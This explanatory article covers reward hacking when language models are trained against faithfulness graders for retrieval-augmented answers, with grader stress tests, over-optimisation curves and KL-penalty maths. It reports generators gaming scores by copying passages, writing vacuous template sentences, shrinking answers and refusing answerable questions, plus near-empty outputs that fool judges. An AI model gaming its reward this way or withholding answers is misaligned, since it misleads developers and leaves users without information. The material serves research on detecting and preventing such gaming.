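In RAG, a judge that relies on memory is likely to pass the sentence about 1930, because it is true and well known. A generator trained on that judge's scores would earn credit for adding famous facts that the passages don't contain. It could also lose credit for following a passage newer than the judge's knowledge.

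Removing the passages altogether can reveal a different fault. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, an evaluation toolkit, to score several systems for faithfulness. The systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages, and the score without any passages was 0.978. DeepEval checks for claims that contradict the context, so it has nothing to check them against when the context is empty. The sentence about 1930 passes on that criterion no matter how good the judge is.

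### Edits that should lower the score

The test needs harmful edits as well as harmless ones, because a grader that gave every answer 0.8 would pass any test that only checks whether harmless edits leave the score unchanged. QuestEval was nearly as unresponsive. Its scores were unaffected by the added source sentences, but they also showed no meaningful improvement when people corrected the errors.

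Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven language model judges on deciding whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits, such as changes of format, tone or word order. The judges kept their verdicts on an average of 94.5% of these edits, but changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim too broad or too confident. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict just 21% of the time, so a generator that turns a passage's "may" into "does" would often escape a penalty from such judges.

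Judges catch wrong facts more reliably, but they can miss an error when the correct fact appears beside it. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered one fact in the passages for each question and had models answer from the altered text. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked the answers against the original passages. They flagged 84.6% of the answers that gave only the false value, but 66.7% of those that gave both the false and true values. Only 45 answers gave both, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

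Varying the amount of damage also helps. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, made four increasingly wrong versions of each correct answer. A good grader should lower its score at every step. The factual correctness measure in RAGAS, which splits answers into claims, tracked the damage better than prompted judges. However, this measure compared each version with a correct answer instead of with passages, so the result may not apply to faithfulness.

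### A short procedure

A developer can start with a few hundred answers from the generator that will be trained, including some with known errors. The table shows a basic set of edits to the Eiffel Tower answer and its passages.

| Edit | Example | Desired change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the error | Delete the sentence about 1930 | Rise |
| Add an empty sentence | "This answer is consistent with the passages." | No rise |
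| Replace the answer with an empty sentence | The same sentence alone | Fall |
| Add an irrelevant source sentence | "Its square base measures 125 metres on each side." | No rise |
| Reword a sentence | "The height of the tower is 330 metres." | None |
| Change a fact | "It opened on 15 June 1889." | Fall |
| Give a true and a false value | "It opened on 15 May 1889, or on 15 June." | Fall |
| Remove the evidence | Delete the opening passage | Fall |
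| Contradict common knowledge | Change 330 to 350 in the height passage only | Fall |

People should check a sample of the edits before anyone interprets the scores. Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad sentences without changing their meaning, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. Human annotators judged that about two thirds of the first batch of 46 edits changed how much the sentence claimed. Better prompts didn't solve this, but a program that searched for such phrases cut the share to 11%. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) saves some of this work by generating and validating both harmless and harmful edits.

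It is most useful to compare the gain from adding an empty sentence with the gain from correcting a real error in the same answers. If the empty sentence raises the score by 0.12 and the correction raises it by 0.13, training rewards padding almost as much as accuracy. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020), an early framework for testing such metrics, suggests two other reference points, the scores of a good reference text and of a random text written for another source. If a grader gives these two texts similar scores, it has little room to register an improvement.

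Small gains also matter, because GRPO can turn even a slight lead over the rest of the group into a large advantage. The developer should therefore check how often edits raise the score and look at the largest increases as well as the average. When an edit raises the score, scoring each sentence separately shows whether the grader misjudged a sentence or the formula rewarded a correct verdict.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because artificial errors can be easier to detect than the ones models make. Gabriel and colleagues found this with FEQA, a metric based on question answering. Its score fell steadily as they inserted more errors into one-sentence news summaries, but it had almost no correlation with human labels on 250 model-written summaries of the same kind of article.

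A fixed list also contains only the weaknesses that someone thought to test, and training can expose others. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which they found when a training run collapsed. The generator's answers had shrunk to generic opening phrases of under 30 tokens, with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct even though it had the reference answer. The researchers then tried similar near-empty answers on other judges, and on some question sets GPT-4o accepted a single punctuation mark up to 35% of the time.

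Before training, a developer can partly imitate this search by sampling many answers to each question and reading the ones the grader scores highest. The developer can add any odd answers found this way, or later in training, to the list of edits for the next grader.

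## How optimisation strength separates score from quality

Best-of-n selection favours answers that the grader overrates as well as answers that are good. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

If the grader's errors are independent, normally distributed and vary as much as quality does, half of the gain in score is a real gain in quality. When both have a standard deviation of 1, the grader overrates the best-scoring of four answers by 0.73 on average and the best-scoring of 1,000 by 2.29, and true quality rises by the same amounts. Quality can fall as the number of answers grows only if the errors behave differently, for example if the grader consistently overrates a feature that poor answers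 can have.

### Three causes of exploitable errors

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, describe three ways a grader can learn such a pattern: noise in its training labels, spurious features in its training data, and answers unlike any it was trained on. They trained small generators to demonstrate each.

The researchers used Sudoku to study label noise. They trained a checker on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. They mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid and made sure that only these grids ended in 7. The checker was 99.3% accurate on test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they then tried. After reinforcement learning against this checker, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7. The average reward passed 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid, compared with 74.7% for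 a generator that simply imitated the grids labelled valid. The checker could not have learned this rule if the labelling errors had been scattered at random.

Spurious features can mislead a grader even when every label is correct. Pang and colleagues trained a reward model on errors that experts had marked in translations. The experts had found nothing wrong with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), so the reward model learned to score ellipses highly. By the end of the generator's training, more than three quarters of its translations contained one. The translations' BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning. In another run, the generator inserted the word "conduct" where it made no sense.

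The demonstration with unfamiliar answers used a faithfulness grader that was 79% accurate at judging whether an article supported a summary. The shortest summary in the grader's training data was seven tokens long, but more than 90% of the summaries from a generator trained against it had two tokens or fewer. Passing them wasn't clearly an error, since a two-token summary contains almost nothing that an article could fail to support.

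These experiments used small models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality under ordinary best-of-n still rises and then falls as n grows. Subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that looked unlike typical ones kept quality improving with n. This suggests that unfamiliar answers caused much of the decline.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They scaled the scores so that the starting generator averaged 0 and the gold scores had a standard deviation of 1.

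Two formulas fitted the gold score $R$, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimisation reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues suggest that independent noise lowers $\alpha$, while $\beta$ mostly reflects answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

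Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

At twice this distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*,$$

and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

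The researchers found both formulas by trying different functional forms, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right very close to that point.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods, so the peak was higher and came at a larger KL divergence. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The generator's size mattered less than one might expect, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The two methods have separate coefficients, and reinforcement learning moves the generator much further in KL for the same gain, so a developer can't carry a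 safe KL value over from one method to the other.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. They use the best-of-n formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, and take the KL divergence as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The last column shows what quality would be if $\beta$ were zero.

| n | KL | d | True quality | Without the β term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
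| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.82 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.40 | 2.87 |

The peak is at $d = 1/0.6 \approx 1.67$, or a KL divergence of 2.78, and n = 43 comes closest to it. Four samples give almost three quarters of the largest possible gain. Using 1,000 samples takes 250 times as much work as using four, and the answer is only slightly better.

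The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.6 moves the peak to n = 4, while halving it to 0.15 moves the peak to about n = 180,000. That is far more samples than anyone would draw for one question, so in practice quality would only rise as n increases.

The curves are averages over many questions, and scores on single questions are much more erratic. Gao and colleagues give the answers that the proxy scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the top answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55.

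### What a KL penalty does

In best-of-n a developer limits optimisation by choosing n. In reinforcement learning each update builds on the one before, so the generator keeps moving away from its starting point unless something holds it back. A KL penalty is the usual restraint. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the best possible generator gives each answer $a$ the probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{s(a)/\lambda},$$

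where $\pi_0(a)$ is the answer's probability under the starting model and $s(a)$ is its score.

If one answer to the Eiffel Tower question scores 0.67 and another scores 1.00, training with $\lambda = 1$ multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by 1.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the factor is 28, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ it is about 300 trillion. The penalty therefore controls how strongly the score reshapes the generator, but it doesn't correct the score. The copied sentence about the opening date also scores 1.00, so training raises its probability by the same factor as the complete answer's.

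The penalty can be harmful if the grader accepts both honest and gamed answers. It then pulls the generator towards the starting model's mix of the two, even where training would otherwise have found a better mix. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), strengthening the penalty lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 for this reason.

Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved, with or without a penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Stopping early helps if training ends near the gold score's peak, but the proxy score doesn't show where that peak is. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a judge built on Qwen3-14B,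 gamed the judge in much the same way at every penalty weight tested, from 0.001 to 0.1. Some recent training runs omit the penalty from GRPO, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### When a KL penalty fails completely

A KL penalty limits the gap between score and quality only if large gains in score require large changes in the generator's output distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this condition does not hold when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. A generator can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, while its answers get no better.

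A generator can raise its average score despite a KL penalty by very rarely producing a vastly overrated answer. Suppose the starting model's answers score above $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A generator that gives such an answer once in every thousand raises its average score by at least 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. If it gives an answer scoring above a million once in every million, the average still rises by at least 1, but the divergence is only about 0.00003. Almost every answer stays the same, so average quality barely changes. If scores were normally distributed, the penalty would prevent this, because scoring above 1,000 once in every thousand answers would require a divergence of about 500.

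Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit. The scores of the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

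If real reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't easily explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because error and quality are not independent. For example, a grader could score very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. Its average error would be zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all of its highest scores would go to mediocre answers.

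The share of supported sentences can't exceed 1, so an answer that appears once in a thousand can raise the average by at most 0.001. This rules out the catastrophic case. Reward models that return unbounded numbers, like those trained for RAG, lack this protection. For these, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. At order 2, the generator that scores above 1,000 once in every thousand answers would have a Rényi divergence of 6.9, compared with a KL divergence of 0.013. In the paper's experiments, Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold scores in better agreement than KL penalties did. The paper also proves that the expected score under best-of-n grows slowly even when the tail is heavy. Best-of-n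 can make an answer at most n times as likely, so an answer that occurs once in a billion remains rare.

### More recent evidence

In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the proxy's training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. In their theoretical model the largest gain in quality grows roughly as

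$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, more optimisation brings no further benefit and may do harm. The KL divergence of best-of-n also grows with $\log n$, so this suggests raising n roughly in proportion to the amount of training data.

For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so these results barely distinguish the two. They do rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, which explained 57.1% and 80.3%. Returns diminish steeply under either logarithmic fit. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. Aouad and colleagues approximated the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers with the exponential formula above, rather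 than training generators, so the result may not hold for a real training run.

Models trained with DPO can also be over-optimised, even though DPO uses no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 to measure how often the summaries beat human-written ones. As they let the models move further from the starting model, the win rate rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula fitted this pattern well, and a simple quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Models with loose limits on this movement often peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The largest model showed little or no decline under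 IPO, one of the two related methods.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to answers that are missing from the data. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each pair. If one pair prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A, the loss is lowest whenever training has changed both probabilities by the same factor. This is true even if both have fallen almost to zero and a third answer, which nobody judged, has become likely instead. A developer who uses a faithfulness grader to label DPO pairs therefore faces this risk as well as the grader's own errors.

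Reinforcement learning against preference models still produces a decline in quality. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained generators for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but results on external benchmarks eventually fell.

### Where a faithfulness grader might peak

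All of these curves come from graders of general preference, and most use another model to measure quality. Gao and colleagues note that their gold and proxy models may make correlated errors, and that their setup can't capture differences between the gold model and what people want. Their charts don't show what KL divergence would be safe for a faithfulness grader.

There may not even be a peak. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possibilities: as optimisation increases, quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. For best-of-n, the outcome depends on how good the answers are at each level of the grader's ranking. If $q(u)$ is the average quality of answers at percentile $u$, running from 0 to 1, the expected quality of the winner is

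$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

As n grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates at the top of the ranking, so a few overrated answers there can decide the outcome.

Ties complicate this for faithfulness graders, because many answers can share a perfect score. If half of a generator's answers score 1, the rest score 0, and the system breaks ties at random, best-of-n can at most double any answer's probability. The KL divergence then never exceeds $\log 2$ (about 0.69), even at n = 1,000, where the usual formula gives 5.9. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. Near-ties are riskier, because a difference between 0.98 and 0.99 may be mostly grader error. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that when many answers score close to the maximum, a system should select less aggressively than best-of-n. Their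 tests covered mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, but not faithfulness.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxies made fewer exploitable errors, but a larger checker wouldn't remove a shortcut that the scoring formula itself rewards, such as copying a sentence. A drop in quality between the start and end of training, like the fall in exact match that Pham and colleagues saw, doesn't show whether quality rose first.

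For best-of-n, a developer can estimate the curve directly. Khalaf and colleagues' method takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true quality scores, ranks them by proxy score, and finds the n that maximises the integral. The true scores can come from a stronger judge that would be too expensive to run on every answer. The estimate is least reliable for large n, because it then depends on very few answers. At n = 1,000 the average winner is at the 99.9th percentile, and a small labelled sample rarely includes an answer that high.

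## Training on the share of supported sentences

Training a generator on a faithfulness score can work. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The reward was an entailment model's log-probability that the article supported the whole summary, and training included a KL penalty.

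The share of summaries that the entailment model accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. The share that human raters found fully supported also rose, from 27.3% to 56.6%. These gains of 31 and 29 points are almost equal, so most of the improvement was probably real. The raters also found the new summaries more concise and better at covering the important points, and the generator copied only slightly longer stretches of text than before.

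The generator still took some shortcuts. The average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 cases in which the entailment model's label for a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the generator had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had made one vaguer, for example by saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". A smaller T5 model, with 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

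Two features of the task may have helped. Nearly three quarters of the original summaries contained something unsupported, so there was plenty of room for real improvement. Each summary was also only one sentence long, so the generator could not raise an average score by adding copied sentences. RAG answers lack both features, since they usually have several sentences, most of which are already supported.

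### Copied, authored and vacuous sentences

Pham and colleagues studied RAG answers directly. They trained four open-weight models (Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people have marked the hallucinations. They tested the models on separate questions from both sources and on three question sets left out of training (ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA). The score was the share of sentences to which Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B gave at least a 50% probability of being supported.

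To see where the score came from, the researchers sorted sentences by origin. A sentence is copied if at least half of its words fall within runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. Any other sentence is authored. An authored sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it when given only the question, with no passages. Here is how some sentences about the Eiffel Tower would fare, assuming the checker makes no mistakes:

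| Sentence | Kind |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall." | Authored, supported |
| "It opened on 15 May 1889." | Copied |
| "It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930." | Authored, unsupported |
| "The Eiffel Tower has an opening date." | Vacuous |

The copying test is crude. In the second row, five of the sentence's six words match the opening passage, although this is the natural way to give the date. The test also misses close paraphrases and counts them as authored.

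Before any training, Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from each model. The checker rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and the question set. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, it rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones. In 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth, human annotators had marked errors in 12.2% of the authored sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones, so the difference isn't just a bias in the checker.

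### How copying raises the score

Copied sentences really are more faithful, then, and this is what makes the average easy to raise. Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied. Let $s_c$ be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts and $s_a$ the share of authored ones. The number of supported sentences is $n_c s_c + (n - n_c)s_a$. Dividing by $n$, and writing $\rho = n_c/n$ for the copied share, gives the score

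$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a).$$

If $s_a$ and $s_c$ stay fixed, the score rises linearly with $\rho$ whenever the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones. For example, if $s_a = 0.80$ and $s_c = 0.95$, the score is $0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.845$ when 30% of sentences are copied. It rises to 0.92 when 80% are copied, even though one in five of the generator's own sentences is unsupported in both cases.

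The line also implies a limit on the score that copying alone can achieve. The rejection rates for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA correspond to $s_a = 0.847$ and $s_c = 0.958$, so an answer made entirely of copied sentences would be expected to score about 0.96. A generator that scores higher must also have changed which sentences it copies or what it writes itself.

Selection produces the same effect without training. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of the eight sampled answers, the copied share rose for every model and question set. The effect does not depend on the five-word rule either. They ranked authored, non-vacuous sentences from two of the models by how closely their wording followed the nearest sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 91.4% of the closest third and 74.8% of the most distant third. A generator can therefore raise its score gradually by matching the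 passages' wording more closely, long before any sentence counts as copied.

### Results for Qwen3.5-9B

The table gives ASQA results for the original model and five versions trained to raise the score. "Copied" is the percentage of words that fall within five-word matches with the passages, and "vacuous" is the percentage of supported authored sentences that are vacuous.

| Training | Score | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied | Refusals | Vacuous |
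|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Plain GRPO raised the score close to its maximum. The answers became shorter within the first quarter of training, and the copied share passed 70% by the midpoint. By the end, 81% of answers contained no sentence the model had written itself, up from 15%. The drop in exact match mainly reflects missing content, because a 14-word answer can lose marks just by leaving things out. It doesn't mean that the answers had become false.

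Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut under the same training. Its copied share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its answers came to follow a template whose most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its score was 99.8, but exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. Copying is therefore only one way to raise this score, and a developer who monitored only the score and the copied share would have thought the Llama run was going well.

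### Penalties that moved the problem

With GRPO's default weight of 0.04, a KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. Pham and colleagues argue, without testing it, that no other weight would remove the shortcuts, because a stronger penalty shrinks the gain in score along with them. Under the formula for the best possible generator with a KL penalty, a weight of 0.04 still multiplies the odds of an answer that scores 1.00 over one that scores 0.67 by about 4,000, so a heavier penalty might have given a better compromise.

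The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the copied share from the score. For Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers set the multiple to 0.071, the gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ they had measured on the training questions, so that a copied sentence would on average score no higher than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model now declined to answer 64.5% of ASQA questions and about 95% of those in ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that call for explanations.

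A typical refusal was "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question," which contains almost nothing that a checker could reject. The checker must have accepted most of the refusals, because the model scored 92.0 while refusing so often.

Many of the refusals were wrong. One question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, and the passage stated that the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery. After training with either penalty, Qwen3.5-4B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Across all models and question sets, Gemma-4-31B rated 47.2% of the questions that the copy-penalty models refused as at least partly answered by the passages, compared with under 15% of those that the original models refused.

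Pham and colleagues also trained with DPO on pairs of answers from the original model, which did less damage. Copying rose to 53.4% and exact match fell by 3.7 points, while refusals and vacuous sentences became rarer. When they repeated the training with pairs whose copied shares differed by at most two percentage points and whose lengths differed by at most one sentence, copying still rose, to 44.9%. This may be because the checker favours wording close to the passages, and two answers can copy the same share of five-word runs while one paraphrases the passages more closely.

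The size of these effects varies across the other models. Under the copy penalty, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 10.4% of ASQA questions, though its answers shrank from 24 words to 14. The KL penalty worked fairly well on the same model. Averaged over the five question sets, the share of authored sentences that Gemma-4-31B judged unsupported fell from 17.9% to 12.5%. The number of supported authored sentences per answer hardly changed, exact match on ASQA fell by less than one point, and copying rose by only about three points.

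Pham and colleagues report that the two penalties led to a shortcut in nine out of ten combinations of model and question set. They count a result as a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rise by more than three percentage points, or if length falls by more than 15%. This rule flags 55 of the 60 results for the two penalties and a third method that rewards each sentence separately. Raising the three-point threshold to ten points reduces this to 29. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

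Comparisons of whole answers still favour the original models. Two language model judges, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, were instructed to choose the answer that would serve a reader better and to treat quotation as neither a merit nor a fault. Averaged over all models and question sets, training with the KL penalty raised the score from 83.5 to 92.7, but the resulting answers won about 43% of comparisons with the original model's. Answers from models trained with the copy penalty won 35% with one judge and 31% with the other.

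### Why GRPO reinforces copied sentences

GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of the answer that contains it. Suppose it samples two answers to the Eiffel Tower question. Both state the height and the opening date in the generator's own words. The first also copies the sentence about the square base, and the second adds the sentence about 1930. The first scores 1 and the second scores 2/3, so their advantages are +1 and −1.

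The update raises the probability of the height and the date in one answer and lowers it in the other, and these changes roughly cancel out. The net effect is that the copied sentence becomes more likely and the unsupported one less likely. The generator has learned to replace a risky sentence with a copied one, although the user asked about neither the base nor the record. Deleting the sentence about 1930 would have raised the second answer's score to 1 as well, so training also rewards writing less.

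Pham and colleagues worked out how GRPO would change the likelihood of each sentence in their samples from the original models. The table excludes sentences from answers that score exactly the group's average, because the update would make them neither more nor less likely. For the rest, it shows how often the update would make each kind of sentence more likely.

| Kind of sentence | Made more likely |
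|---|---|
| Copied | 72.0% |
| Authored, supported and not vacuous | 75.5% |
| Vacuous | 58.8% |
| Authored and unsupported | 20.7% |

GRPO clearly discourages unsupported sentences, but it hardly distinguishes copied sentences from supported ones that the generator wrote itself. The supported ones do slightly better than copied sentences in the table, but the generator can't be sure that a sentence it writes will be supported. The update would favour 61% of all the sentences it wrote itself, supported or not, compared with 72% of copied sentences, so copying is safer.

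Scoring sentences individually doesn't remove this advantage. When Pham and colleagues rewarded each supported sentence separately, every model still copied more after training than before on all five question sets, because a copied sentence received full credit. Their proposed reward therefore also withholds credit from copied and vacuous sentences.

### Combining faithfulness with correctness

A faithfulness reward did better as a small addition to a reward for correct answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent, a model that alternates between reasoning and searching before it answers. A 14-billion-parameter grader, trained to reproduce Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts, judged whether the agent's reasoning made proper use of the search results. The faithfulness reward had a weight of 0.05, against 1 for exact match.

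| Faithfulness reward | Exact match | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| From the first step | 0.433 | 0.766 |
| Phased in after the first pass through the data | 0.447 | 0.697 |

The figures are averages over seven question sets. Zhou and colleagues call the middle row reward hacking because it has the highest faithfulness score but lower accuracy than the phased-in version. They suggest that an early faithfulness reward discourages the agent from exploring different ways of reasoning. Yet the agent in the middle row was no less accurate than the one without any faithfulness reward, so it only missed the phased-in version's gain in accuracy. The faithfulness scores are weaker evidence than the exact-match scores because they come from the same grader that supplied the reward.

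*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives correctness a similar role. It uses HHEM-2.1 to score each sentence of a model's reasoning, but applies the scores only when the final answer is correct. It still adds a penalty based on information gain to limit reward hacking.

### Whether copying is gaming

Some readers want the source's own words. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) reports a survey in which people preferred search engines to chatbots for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from. When the researchers then had people evaluate answers to 480 questions, checking a paraphrased sentence against its source took over 40% longer than checking a quoted one, and some freer answers took up to three times as long.

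But people also found answers more useful the further they moved from quotation. When asked how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoting system strung together nine excerpts, including instructions for pricking a finger. A freer version condensed them into four sentences. The quoted answers also had quotation marks and citations, so readers could see exactly what to check. Pham and colleagues told the model to answer in its own words without citation markers, so the copying that GRPO produced went against their instructions and gave readers little of this help.

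Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, make the strongest case for copying. They found that the models that copied most on RAGTruth also hallucinated least, and used DPO to train models to prefer answers that copied heavily. Starting from only 365 questions and their passages, they beat the best competing method by 12 to 25 percentage points in accuracy on part of the FaithEval benchmark. On ordinary passages, average accuracy rose from 90.3% to 95.7%. The accuracy measure doesn't use a faithfulness grader, so a grader's bias toward copied text can't explain the gain.

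However, the FaithEval passages deliberately contradict common knowledge, and an answer is correct if it follows them. For the misprinted Eiffel Tower passage, the correct answer would be 350 metres. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way may reproduce errors and biases in its sources. Their method also rewards more than copying, because the training answers had to pass tests of relevance and fluency, and the researchers added a correct answer to the preferred response where one was available. Prompts that allowed only extracted sentences generally made the text less fluent.

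Copied text can also be faithful but irrelevant to the question. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, describe how Bing Chat, asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations were the most accurate of the four search engines they tested, but its answers were rated the least useful. Across the four, citation accuracy and usefulness had a correlation of −0.96, although four systems are too few to establish a general rule and their usefulness ratings were close together.

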